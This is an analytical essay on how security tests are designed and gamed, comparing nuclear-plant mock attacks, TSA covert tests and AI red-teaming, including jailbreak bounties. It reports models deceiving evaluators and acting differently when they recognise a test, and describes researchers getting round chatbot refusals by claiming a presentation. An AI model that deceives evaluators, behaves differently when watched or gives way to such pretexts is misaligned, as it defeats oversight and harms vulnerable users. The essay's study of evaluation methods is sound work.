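AI developers recruit attackers from a wider range of places than the NRC did. Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for flaws they found in its constitutional classifiers, a set of filters that check what users type and what the model answers. Specialist testing firms and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also helped. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to these filters. They credit two colleagues with attacking it, and thank freelancers, AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

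These groups have different incentives. A freelancer paid only for breaking the safeguards has a strong reason to try, unlike a guard who plays the attacker at his own plant. An employee may be just as motivated, but works for a company that wants to release its model. Government testers have no product to sell, but they may need the developer's cooperation to get useful access.

However, paying for success limits how long each person keeps trying, because a freelancer who doubts they can win the prize will sensibly do something else. A large total of hours can therefore consist of many brief attempts, none of which resembles the effort of a determined attacker.

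### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a private bounty and a public challenge. The goal in each was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | over 3,000 hours | about 3,700 hours |
| Duration | two months | one week, February 2025 |
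| Forbidden questions | ten | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Prizes offered | up to $15,000 | $10,000 for the first to pass every question; $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Outcome | no universal jailbreak | four entrants passed every question, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The bounty averaged about 16 hours per person, or roughly two hours a week, though the total sounds large. A determined attacker could put in 16 hours over a long weekend.

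The two tests counted participants differently. In the bounty, active participants were those who had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. In the challenge, 13,960 people spent a total of more than 10,000 hours, but only the 339 who had answered at least one question were counted, so this group had already shown some talent for the task.

Crowd size may not be the only reason the results differed, because the two tests also differed in other ways. The bounty tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, while the challenge tested an improved version. The challenge also used different questions and automatically told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Crowd size could still have mattered, because a larger crowd is more likely to include the rare person who can defeat the whole system, and in a security test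 the best attacker matters more than the average one.

The prizes may also have mattered. Anthropic announced them on the third day of the challenge, and nobody passed every question until the sixth. The money may have attracted better attackers or persuaded existing ones to continue, or the attackers may just have needed five days of practice. Anthropic paid the four successful entrants $55,000 in total, about $15 for each hour the 339 participants spent on the challenge.

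Luck could also explain the difference, even if the two systems were equally easy to break. Suppose that one in every 339 experienced attackers can find a universal jailbreak, as in the challenge. There would then be a 58% chance that none of the bounty's 183 attackers could find one, assuming they were equally skilled.

If Anthropic had stopped after the bounty, it could truthfully have reported that attackers found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. But if successes come at a steady rate, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one success per 1,000 hours of effort. The challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours, well within the range the bounty had left open.

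The choice of prize also affected which weaknesses people looked for. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty sought only a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Participants motivated by the prize money would have had less reason to look for such a partial method.

### Expert hours to a jailbreak

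Testers can measure how long attackers took to succeed, as well as whether they succeeded. This is useful when every system eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

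*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, reports that the underlying times rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards.

The improvement is real for the model concerned, but it does not extend to AI safeguards in general. Davies reports that safeguards took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a figure for biology is a poor guide to other kinds of harm. He also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on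 safeguards, which developers can do for one kind of harm and neglect for another.

The measured time also depends on the attacker's skill. An attack that takes an AISI specialist seven hours might take a beginner months, or almost no time if the beginner finds the specialist's method online. Experts improve too, and if AISI's testers were better by the time they attacked the newer model, the safeguards improved by more than a factor of 40.

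The ratio of these times to the thousands of hours that Anthropic's participants spent would be meaningless, because the tests concerned different systems and perhaps different standards of success. But the figures suggest that an hour of red-teaming is not a standard unit. A regulator who reads that a system withstood 3,000 hours of attack needs to know who the attackers were, just as a plant's record means little unless the regulator knows whether soldiers or off-duty managers attacked it.

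### Attackers who know too much

The attackers in all of these examples may have been too weak. Developers and plant owners often make the opposite complaint, that testers know things no real attacker would, so a successful attack exaggerates the danger.

The complaint is sometimes right. Anthropic gave two reasons why its public challenge was easier than real misuse. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left its filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The universal jailbreak therefore proves that someone could defeat unchanged filters with a grader's feedback, but not that a terrorist working alone would have managed it.

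Mock attackers at nuclear plants should have some inside knowledge. The NRC's rule gives them enough to identify the equipment they need to destroy, as well as help from an insider, because real attackers might have both. Lyman complains that the exercises let the insider do too little. The industry's worry that the mock attackers are over-practised is more reasonable, since a squad that has rehearsed at dozens of plants may be more skilled than the attackers in the threat description.

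A sensible way to judge a mock attacker's advantage is to ask whether a real attacker could buy, steal or copy it, or gain it by waiting. Plans of a plant pass this test if an employee could sell them, as does knowledge of how an AI system's filters work if a determined user could learn it by trial and error. Access to the verdicts of Anthropic's grader mostly fails the test, although someone who copies a finished jailbreak no longer needs the grader. Copying matters more for AI than for nuclear plants, because a squad's marksmanship can't be shared online the way a jailbreak can.

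A failed attack is stronger evidence of security if the attackers had inside information. If they succeed, testers still have to work out how much that information helped. They could measure this by running two equally skilled teams, one with the information and one without, and comparing how long they take. If the informed team needs an hour and the other needs a month, the defence depends largely on secrecy, and a regulator should ask how many people know the secret.

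## Announced tests and defences raised for the occasion

A mock attack measures a site's defences on the day of the test, but a regulator needs to know how good they are on ordinary days. Defenders who know the date can bring in more guards, put up another fence and practise for weeks, then go back to normal once the inspectors have left. Even an accurate test result can therefore be a poor guide to the site's defences the following month.

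The best data on this problem come from the exercises the NRC ran at nuclear plants between 1991 and 2001. According to GAO, the NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice so they could assemble the second team of guards an exercise requires. Companies did not have to report what else they changed in those months. NRC officials said that many of them added guards, fences or defensive positions that the plant did not normally have.

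### GAO's comparison

GAO's 2003 review covered 80 inspection reports, and each inspection could include several mock attacks. In 45 of the inspections, the plant had strengthened its defences or given its guards extra training. In the other 35, the plant appeared to use only the defences in its NRC-approved security plan.

| Defences during the inspection | Inspections | Plant lost at least one mock attack | Failure rate |
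|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, or guards specially trained | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| As set out in the security plan | 35 | 19 | 54% |

The failure rate was 32 percentage points lower at the plants that had prepared. If preparation made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The size of the gap is much less certain, because with so few inspections the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 53 points. That interval is slightly too narrow, since 12 sites seem to have been inspected twice and their results are not independent.

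If preparation explains the whole gap, then without it about 24 of the 45 prepared plants would have lost a mock attack, rather than 10, and the NRC would have recorded about 43 failures instead of 29.

### Which plants prepared

The plants chose whether to prepare, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A manager who knew his defences were weak had more reason to strengthen them before the inspectors came. If the weakest plants prepared the most, they would have done even worse than 54% without preparation, and the true effect is larger than 32 points. But a rich, well-run company might prepare thoroughly and also have better guards all year, and then part of the gap would have existed without the preparation. GAO had no measure of how good each plant was before it prepared, so its figures cannot separate these explanations.

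Timing could also explain part of the gap, but not all of it. From November 2000 the NRC no longer let plants add guards, barriers or defensive positions for an exercise, and it ran only eight more inspections before the programme stopped. Most of those eight presumably belong to the unprepared group, and the attackers may have been tougher by then. But even if all eight were in that group and the plants failed every one, 11 of the other 27 unprepared plants (41%) would still have failed.

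The records themselves are a bigger problem. GAO found only 11 reports that mentioned extra guards. An NRC official told GAO that the real number was higher, and that 52 of the first 55 inspections had used more guards than the security plan called for. On average these plants exceeded their plans by 80%, so a plant that was supposed to have ten guards would have fielded 18. (CBS News turned this average into a maximum when it reported that plants often had "as much as 80 percent more" guards.)

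If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 inspections took place without extra guards. GAO put 35 in its unprepared group, so at least seven of those plants, and probably more, were in the wrong group.

How this affects the comparison depends on why inspectors left the extra guards out of their reports. If the omissions were unrelated to who won, the mistake makes the effect look smaller than it is, because some well-defended plants lower the failure rate of the "unprepared" group. For instance, if exactly seven plants were in the wrong group and they failed at the prepared plants' rate of 22%, the remaining 28 must have failed about 62% of the time. The gap would then be 40 points rather than 32.

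But inspectors may have been more likely to mention extra guards when the plant won, as a caveat to its success. In the most extreme case, all seven misplaced plants had lost. Moving them to the prepared group would raise that group's failure rate to 33% and lower the other group's to 43%, leaving a gap of only 10 points. With more than seven misplaced plants, the gap could disappear.

GAO was probably right that preparation helped, since it would be very surprising if 80% more guards made no difference, but the comparison can't show how much it helped. The official's count is more damaging to the programme than the two percentages, because it implies that almost none of the first 55 inspections tested the guard force that would have faced a real attack.

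### Making the preparations permanent

The NRC official said that plants could reduce their security to its previous level after the exercise, and that the NRC could do nothing about it. The agency could hold a company only to its security plan, which did not include the extra measures.

DOE also gave its sites up to a year's notice and let them strengthen their defences, but it required them to add any enhancement to their security plans. Its inspectors made follow-up visits to check that the sites had kept the enhancements. GAO recommended that the NRC either adopt a similar rule or continue its ban on temporary enhancements.

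DOE's rule seems better than a ban. Under a ban, a manager who finds a gap in the fence before the exercise has a reason to leave it until the inspectors have gone. DOE's rule lets him repair it at once, but he has to consider whether he is willing to pay for the repair every year.

The frequency of exercises also matters. DOE's regulations called for one at every facility each year, and its officials said this kept standards up because the next drill was never more than a few months away. A site that knows it will be tested every year is always preparing, so the exercise measures something close to its normal state. A commercial plant that faced an exercise only every eight years could let its defences weaken for seven years before preparing for the next one.

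By 2006 the NRC had improved on this considerably. It planned to inspect each plant every three years and gave only 8 to 12 weeks' notice, so the warning period covered about 5% to 8% of the cycle. GAO still thought the timing too predictable. In each exercise GAO staff watched, the NRC followed the same schedule of night and day attacks, and the attackers typically moved soon after the agreed start. NRC officials replied that the attackers sometimes waited longer to keep the guards uncertain.

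### The case for giving notice

Some notice is necessary when the defenders carry loaded weapons. According to CBS News' *Flaws Found In Nuke Safety Drills*, the NRC and the industry argued that an exercise without warning could end with someone being shot. That danger is a weak argument for 12 months' notice, since the NRC later managed with three months or less, and it does not explain the extra guards. Peter Stockton, an investigator at POGO, told CBS News that he found it "mystifying" that plants could inflate their guard forces.

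Preparation can also make a site safer. GAO accepted that it gave companies a chance to examine their security and improve it where it was lacking. If a regulator mainly wants plants to find and repair weaknesses, repairs made before the inspectors arrive serve that aim, as long as they last.

Failing an announced exercise is stronger evidence of weakness than failing a surprise one, though passing it is weaker evidence of strength. Ten plants lost a mock attack even after extra training or reinforcement. If that was the best they could do with months of warning, their ordinary security was probably worse.

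### Scenarios that leaked

Knowing the attackers' plan can help defenders even more than knowing the date. The two guards at Y-12 who watched simulations of all four mock attacks in June 2003 did not know the order, which was secret. But staff of the DOE Office of Inspector General viewed the simulations and saw that certain early events would reveal which attack had begun. Guards also told them that, after the first attack, the order of the other three had become known among the guards.

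The damage could extend to how Y-12 judged its computer simulations. A live test there cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site simulated its responses to various threats and used live tests to check selected simulations. Anyone who trusted the guards' unexpected victories would have concluded that the simulation was too pessimistic, when it may have been right.

Current and former guards described many other ways of gaining an advantage over the years. A guard would follow the mock attackers as they toured the buildings to prepare. Managers parked trucks where defenders could use them as cover, or replaced the guards on the roster with better ones. Some guards disabled the laser equipment that registered hits by taking out the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

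Most of this rests on undocumented testimony. The two Wackenhut employees whom guards had accused of leaks said that training concentrated on the site's most vulnerable points, which the testers also liked to attack, so a guard might wrongly conclude that someone had leaked the target. This could well explain why guards had trained at a building that was later attacked, but it does not explain an exercise in late 2000 or early 2001 in which, according to the testimony, managers told guards the exact number of attackers and the location of a diversion about three weeks beforehand.

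There is better support for the guards' allegation that armed colleagues who normally covered for absences had waited to join the exercises, which could add six or seven defenders. A Wackenhut official had acknowledged to DOE that this had happened in the past. To prevent it, the company recorded where every guard was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. DOE's rule about permanent enhancements could not have prevented this, because the extra defenders were already on the payroll and the site had nothing new to add to its plan.

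Y-12 had another leak in August 2012, when DOE inspectors were examining the site after an intrusion the previous month. An inspector riding in a patrol vehicle at night found a copy of the written test that guards were due to take the next day, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). Supervisors had distributed the test widely, with the answers. They said they thought it was a training aid, although its heading identified it as a test. The Inspector General's office had no direct evidence that they meant to cheat, but found their account hard to believe.

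The test had reached them because DOE's inspectors had sent it to the site's main contractor to check for accuracy. Federal officials at the sites often did not know enough about guard operations to check it themselves. The same difficulty arises whenever only the people being tested understand the system well enough to judge whether the test is fair.

Leaks can also happen by accident. Before each force-on-force exercise, staff walk through the site to check for safety hazards. During one walk, GAO's observers saw an employee make motions that may have revealed that evening's targets to the guards. At another plant, guards could see the attackers taking up their positions inside the fence. GAO did not establish that any guard used these clues. The NRC revised its procedure for the safety walks and told its inspectors to watch for signs that guards knew the plan.

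### Warnings about covert tests

Covert tests are meant to keep staff from knowing about a test in advance, but many people may have to keep the secret. On April 28, 2006, TSA's operations centre emailed about 388 of its staff under the subject line "Notice of Possible Security Test". The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) prints the message in full. It warned that two people with fake identity documents were testing airports around the country, and that they would alter the date on a boarding pass, get through the checkpoint and try to leave a bag on an aircraft. It added that one of them, a woman, had an identity card with a photograph of someone of another ethnicity.

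The inspector general's testers had visited three of the 14 airports on their list. A senior TSA official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it, including four at airports the testers had not yet visited. Nobody at TSA told the inspector general, who therefore had no chance to change the testers or their methods.

TSA (2007) told a congressional committee that there had been "no tip off and no cheating". It said that the warning had started with airport police and other security staff outside TSA, and that the duty officer who passed it on thought the testers might be impostors. The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General did not believe the impostor explanation, because nobody had alerted the FBI or TSA's own intelligence section, as one would expect if staff suspected impostors of trying to put bombs on aircraft. That is a strong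 point against TSA's account. However, the investigation did not compare results at the remaining 11 airports with those at the first three, so it showed that the tests had been disclosed but not that the warning changed any scores.

The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that, between August 2003 and May 2004, control room staff routinely followed covert testers on surveillance cameras and sent descriptions of them to the checkpoints before the testers arrived. Managers had wanted tighter control of the checkpoints after a security breach emptied the largest terminal and journalists ran unauthorised tests. The descriptions stopped when an employee of the screening contractor refused to send any more.

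AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* reported that TSA's undercover teams later no longer tested several neighbouring airports at about the same time. This sensible change was meant to keep news of tests from spreading.

### Tested and deployed AI systems

An AI system's defences can differ between a test and ordinary use, even though there are no extra guards to call in. Developers retrain models, replace filters and rewrite models' hidden instructions, sometimes without changing the product's name. A test result therefore applies to ordinary use only if users get the configuration that was tested.

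Outside testers often receive a model before it is finished. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the company's report on its tests of the model, describes an evaluation of an early version by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic said that the version had a fault, which it fixed before the release. Unlike the exercises at nuclear plants, this test probably made the product look worse than it was. A regulator would need the same tests on the released model to know how much the fix had helped.

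Other tests deliberately leave the safeguards out. For the same system card, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The result is useful evidence of what dangerous knowledge the model has and how much harm could follow if someone defeated the safeguards or stole the weights. But it cannot show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, just as an exercise run without guards cannot show how well they protect a plant. Quoting it as evidence about the released product therefore overstates the danger. People can also understate the danger by treating a good result with filters on as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

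Changes after a test are harder to notice because people keep citing the old result. For example, the figure of 3,000 hours from Anthropic's bounty applies to a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, not to later versions. The prototype's success resembles a nuclear plant's victory with 80% more guards than usual, since both defences were too burdensome to keep up every day.

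DOE's rule would translate fairly well to AI. A developer that wanted credit for a test would have to keep the tested safeguards in the released product, or repeat the test after weakening them. The rule would have to allow some changes, because developers need to block new jailbreaks as soon as they find them. While a plant can keep the same fence for ten years, a filter that nobody updates will probably get worse as attackers learn how to get round it.

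### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test, even if nobody has leaked anything. The guards at Y-12 could have worked out from the first events which scenario had begun, and a model may similarly notice an implausible story, a fictional company or a temptation that is too convenient.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When the company's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. This is better evidence than the remarks alone, because it suggests that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour. It is not conclusive, since suppressing these patterns may change other things as well.

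The 13% figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers could count only the conversations in which the model said it suspected a test, and it may have recognised other tests without saying so. It may also have made some of these remarks out of habit, without acting any differently. The count does not measure how much worse the model behaves when it believes the situation is real, which is what matters to a regulator.

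A test of safeguards can be biased in either direction if the model recognises it. If a request looks like a test, the model may refuse when it would otherwise have answered, which makes the safeguards look stronger. Or it may treat the request as harmless because nobody will act on the answer, and comply more readily than it would with a real criminal. Testers can reduce this bias with more realistic scenarios, such as ones based on conversations with real users. A model responds to the text it receives, so it cannot distinguish a test conversation from a real one if the two look exactly alike.

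## Covert testing at airport checkpoints

A screener who thinks an undercover inspector is an ordinary passenger has no reason to look harder than usual. The test therefore measures how the checkpoint performs on a normal day, unless someone warns the airport, as TSA's operations centre did in 2006. Covert testing avoids the worst fault of the early nuclear exercises, which was that plants had months to prepare.

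Someone still has to decide what the tester carries, how to hide it, and which airport to visit at what hour, and testers differ in how calmly they can lie. These factors can affect the result more than the screeners do. A screener can find a pistol on top of a folded shirt by doing little more than paying attention, but finding bomb parts among chargers and cables requires recognising a bomb. A detection rate of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers carried and how it was hidden.

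### Federal tests before 2001

Before TSA existed, airlines were responsible for screening and usually hired private companies to do it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the screeners by sending agents disguised as passengers through checkpoints. According to a 2000 GAO report, the agents carried two kinds of test object. If screeners missed a standard object, such as a gun, the FAA could fine the airline up to $11,000. The other kind was a simulated bomb, which was harder to spot. The FAA treated it as a training tool and didn't fine anyone when screeners missed it.

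Screeners missed 13% of the test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. The FAA ran the same type of test in both years, so harder tests probably don't explain the rise. GAO blamed low pay, poor training and staff turnover, which by 1998–99 averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports.

The FAA began withholding its test results in 1997, but the trend in later results is public. Two weeks after the September 11 attacks, Dillingham, a GAO director, told Congress in *Vulnerabilities in, and Alternatives for, Preboard Screening Security Operations* that detection rates had kept falling between 1991 and 1999. He added that they fell further as the tests came closer to what a terrorist might do. Screeners may therefore have been getting worse while the tests were getting harder, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the decline.

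The FAA and a foreign government tested their screeners jointly, using the same objects and procedures, and the foreign screeners found the objects at more than twice the American rate. Despite the secrecy, we can infer that the American screeners must have found fewer than half of the objects, since the foreign rate cannot exceed 100%.

GAO also found that the FAA had reported progress that had not happened. The FAA combined the results of its two kinds of test into one detection rate, which rose between 1998 and 1999 even though screeners had become worse at finding both kinds of test object. The real figures are secret, but invented ones show how this can happen.

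| Invented figures | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard objects found | 80% | 78% |
| Simulated bombs found | 40% | 38% |
| Share of tests that used simulated bombs | 50% | 20% |
| Combined detection rate | 60% | 70% |

The combined rate rises by ten points only because the agents carried fewer bombs, which can happen without anyone cheating. FAA officials told GAO that the agents chose their own objects and headquarters had not known the mix would change. GAO recommended separate targets for the two kinds of object. The FAA declined because its parent department wanted to limit the number of official goals.

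Checkpoint tests also miss anyone who bypasses the checkpoint. GAO agents printed fake police credentials and were waved past the screeners at two airports, according to a May 2000 report. The Department of Transportation's inspector general tested the doors and gates at eight airports in 1998 and 1999. His staff reached secure areas in 68% of attempts and boarded aircraft 117 times. After he published those results and airports made improvements, his staff still got in more than 30% of the time.

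### The FAA's red team

The FAA also had a red team of four to eight people, which it set up in 1990 after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Office of Special Counsel (2003), a letter to the president from the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, describes how the red team's tests differed from those of the FAA's local offices. The local testers put simulated bombs in uncluttered bags, where an X-ray operator could easily see them, partly out of "fairness" to the airlines. The red team hid its simulated bombs in cluttered bags, as a terrorist might.

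Bogdan Dzakovic, who led missions for the red team, claimed in testimony to the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that where a local office reported a 90% detection rate in 1998, his team would find about 10% (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). He gave no counts, so the figures are rough. But they could both be accurate, because screeners may have been much better at spotting a bomb in an empty bag than in a full one. The local test was a reasonable way to decide whether an airline deserved a fine, but a poor way to estimate how likely a terrorist was to get a bomb past the screeners.

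Soon after the attacks, Dzakovic filed a disclosure alleging that FAA managers had suppressed the red team's findings to protect the airlines. The Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated and upheld the more general part of the complaint. The red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme, endangering the public. Headquarters did not track whether anyone fixed the problems. It sent airlines letters about the red team's findings but did not routinely copy them to the local offices that were supposed to follow up.

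The inspector general did not find that managers had deliberately suppressed anything. In one disputed case, a 1996 test of checked baggage in Frankfurt, the red team got all 31 of its simulated bombs past the X-ray machines. The FAA had planned 60 attempts but stopped at 31. Dzakovic said nobody had fixed the problem or retested. The inspector general replied that FAA staff had afterwards trained the screeners with X-ray images of the test bags and met German officials. He also said the FAA had expected the failures and wanted them as evidence to persuade Congress to pay for better machines.

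If this is true, the testers' employer stood to gain from a bad result, which is the reverse of the usual worry about mock attacks. The 31 bombs still got through, but an agency that wants to show its equipment is obsolete has a reason to test where the equipment is worst, so the result is a poor guide to other airports.

The two sides also disagreed about the effect of advance notice. In August 1999, the red team's manager told its members to contact the FAA's local security manager before testing explosives-detection machines. He said this would prevent wasted trips, because the machines were often out of service or had no trained operator. Dzakovic said that both airports he warned then scored 100%, and that scores dropped again when he stopped giving warnings. The inspector general found that the overall failure rate had risen slightly after the new policy. Dzakovic objected that many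 agents had ignored the instruction and that the test objects had become harder to detect at about the same time. Those are good reasons to doubt that the overall rate shows the effect of notice. His own two missions are too few to show it either, particularly since he had also taken part in missions with perfect scores before the policy began.

The manager's explanation points to a problem that would exist even without warnings. When the red team found a machine out of order, it recorded a "non-test". The official results therefore covered only working machines with trained operators, although a terrorist could have exploited a broken one.

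The evidence of mismanagement is strong because it comes largely from the FAA's own files. The evidence of suppression rests more on private conversations that the manager denied or could not remember. Dzakovic complained that the inspector general had failed to interview many of his witnesses. The Office of Special Counsel considered the inspector general's findings reasonable, but criticised the department for not saying which managers were responsible. It added that aviation security was seriously compromised whether the managers had suppressed the test results or neglected them.

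### Sixty-seven failures in seventy tests

By September 2003, the new agency had covertly tested only 1% of its nearly 50,000 screeners, according to Government Executive's *TSA falls short in evaluating aviation security programs* (2003). Testing about 500 people could have given a decent national estimate of screener performance if TSA had picked them at random, but it amounted to little more than one screener per commercial airport.

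The most famous result came in June 2015, when ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). In one test, the tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

The numbers came from unnamed officials who had been briefed on the classified results. The inspector general, John Roth, never confirmed them in public, and his account differs from ABC's in some details. ABC reported failures at "dozens" of airports, but Roth (2015), in *TSA*, told Congress that his staff had tested eight. ABC also called the testers "Red Teams", while Roth said they were auditors from his office without any special knowledge or training. Still, he called the results "disappointing and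 troubling", which is at least consistent with 67 failures.

If the figure is right, the failure rate was 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 99%. The interval applies to attempts with similar testers, objects and hiding places, at airports like the eight in the sample. The result doesn't mean that screeners miss about 96% of all weapons. They found nearly 23,000 firearms in the 1990s, and a traveller who has forgotten the gun in his bag is much easier to catch than an auditor trying to hide one.

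The interval is also calculated as if the 70 tests were independent. Tests at the same airport share managers and equipment, so if airports differed greatly, the true uncertainty would be larger. This is less of a concern because Roth said the results were consistent across all eight airports, which included large and small ones and some with private screeners.

Homeland security officials responded that the checkpoint is only one of an airport's layers of security. TSA says the same about its own tests. Roth claimed too much for his tests when he said it would be misleading to imply that they did not accurately reflect "the totality of aviation security", because by his own description he had designed them to test checkpoints.

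People who defend TSA sometimes say that its testers are too good. John Pistole, the agency's former head, told Congress in 2013 that TSA's own red team knows the screening procedures exactly and can hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could. ABC quoted this in its story about the 2015 tests, but the objection is much weaker when applied to Roth's auditors.

### Why it matters that the testers were auditors

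Failing to stop an amateur with a bomb is stronger evidence of a bad checkpoint than failing to stop an expert. If an amateur gets through, it is reasonable to conclude that an expert could too, but an expert's success doesn't show that an amateur could have managed it.

As an invented example, suppose experts get past a good checkpoint 60% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time, while amateurs get past a good one 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. Someone who thinks a checkpoint is equally likely to be good or bad then sees one tester get through. The probability that the checkpoint is bad rises from 50% to 61% if the tester was an expert, and to 90% if the tester was an amateur.

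One weak point in the argument is that an amateur can carry out an expert's plan. Roth's office had audited passenger and baggage screening with covert tests several times since 2004, and someone there presumably knew which hiding places had worked before. An auditor needs no skill to walk through a checkpoint with a device that an experienced colleague has taped to his back. Roth's statement that the auditors lacked special knowledge counts against such expert help, but he did not say publicly who had chosen the objects and hiding places. The relevant skill is that of the whole team, including whoever planned the test.

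### The results since 2015

The inspector general tested the checkpoints again in 2017. According to Smith (2017), in *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, ABC reported a failure rate of around 80%, based on a single unnamed source. The results were again classified, and the inspector general made eight recommendations.

The fall from 96% to 80% may not reflect better screening. The number of tests in the second round is not public, and neither are the objects used. If there were again 70 tests, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall, but a change in the objects could. Such a change improved the FAA's combined rate in 1999.

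No failure rate from a later round appears to be public. In June 2019, DHS OIG told Congress only that covert testing "continues to reveal persistent and troubling problems", and that TSA needed to keep working on them. Any failure rate quoted for American checkpoints today therefore comes from leaks about tests that are at least nine years old.

### Testers whom the screeners know

TSA tests its own checkpoints far more often than the inspector general does, but for years its results were unreliable because the tests were not very covert. In its main programme, staff at each airport organised the tests and recruited people to play passengers. According to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, which draws on a 2016 GAO report, TSA hired outside contractors to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than they had against local testers. TSA officials concluded that the earlier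 pass rates had probably been too high.

The most likely reason is that screeners recognised the testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom screeners would not recognise. One small airport resorted to new employees, the National Guard and FBI staff. Zenko, who studies red teams, adds that a tester can look like a government employee even to a screener who has never met him, and that the tester may want the screener to succeed.

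TSA redesigned its covert tests in 2016, and GAO reviewed the new ones in 2019. Two TSA offices ran them. The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the screening system. It used TSA's annual risk assessment to help choose its tests, and GAO was satisfied with the quality of its results. The Security Operations office tested whether screeners followed procedure. It chose scenarios largely by its officials' professional judgement, so TSA had little assurance that it was testing for the most likely threats.

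GAO examined about 12,000 Security Operations tests from 2017 and another 3,600 from early 2018. It compared airport staff's results with those of headquarters staff on the same tests, and concluded that the office could not ensure the quality of its data. A sample of 12,000 random tests would put the margin of error on a national detection rate below one percentage point, but it would not correct for screeners recognising the tester. Roth's 70 tests used testers the screeners did not know, and may well have come closer to the true detection rate.

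In July 2018, TSA had begun to move all the tests to the Inspection office, which should help with both problems. It had made less progress in fixing the weaknesses it had already found. Since 2015, the Inspection office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process for fixing them, but the process had formally resolved none by September 2018. In some cases TSA took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. It may have reduced some of the dangers informally in the meantime, and GAO (2019) later reported that TSA had added deadlines to the process. Roth (2016) had earlier said in *Frustrated Travelers* that 21 of the 22 corrective actions TSA planned after his 2015 tests were still open, although he was satisfied with the agency's response.

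### Posing as an AI company's customer

In a covert test of an AI service, the tester would open an ordinary account, pay with an ordinary card and behave like a malicious customer. The people who monitor accounts would not know about the test. This could test account monitoring, which AI red-teaming, including Anthropic's public challenge, usually leaves out.

In the test, the model might refuse. If it answers, the monitoring might flag the conversation, and the company might ban the account and, in serious cases, tell the police. A ban does little if the same person can open another account the next day, so the tester should also try to open one.

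These measures can fail separately. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned an account belonging to the person who later committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It banned the account about eight months before the attack but did not tell the police, because it judged that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. Although monitoring had caught the first account, the ban did not keep the attacker out, since the company later said that the attacker had opened a second one.

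Campaign groups already test AI services without telling the companies. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The chatbot often gave warnings but also gave detailed harmful advice, and the researchers got round some refusals by saying they needed the answer for a presentation. Like Roth's auditors, they used no great skill, which makes the failures stronger evidence of weak safeguards.

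But such tests measure only what the chatbot replies. No published covert test appears to have measured how reliably a company's monitoring, bans and police reports work. This is hard to test partly because an AI company can flag an account and watch it without the customer noticing, whereas a tester at an airport knows within minutes whether the screeners have found the bomb. If nothing happens for a month, the tester can't tell whether the company missed the account or is still investigating it. Someone would have to inspect the company's records afterwards. Roth told Congress that his covert testing had been possible only because his auditors had "unfettered access" to the information they needed, and outside researchers have nothing similar at AI companies.

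A company could catch every tester by banning everyone who mentions a virus, so a fair test would also have some testers pose as biology students with legitimate questions. The results should show how many of these testers lost their accounts.

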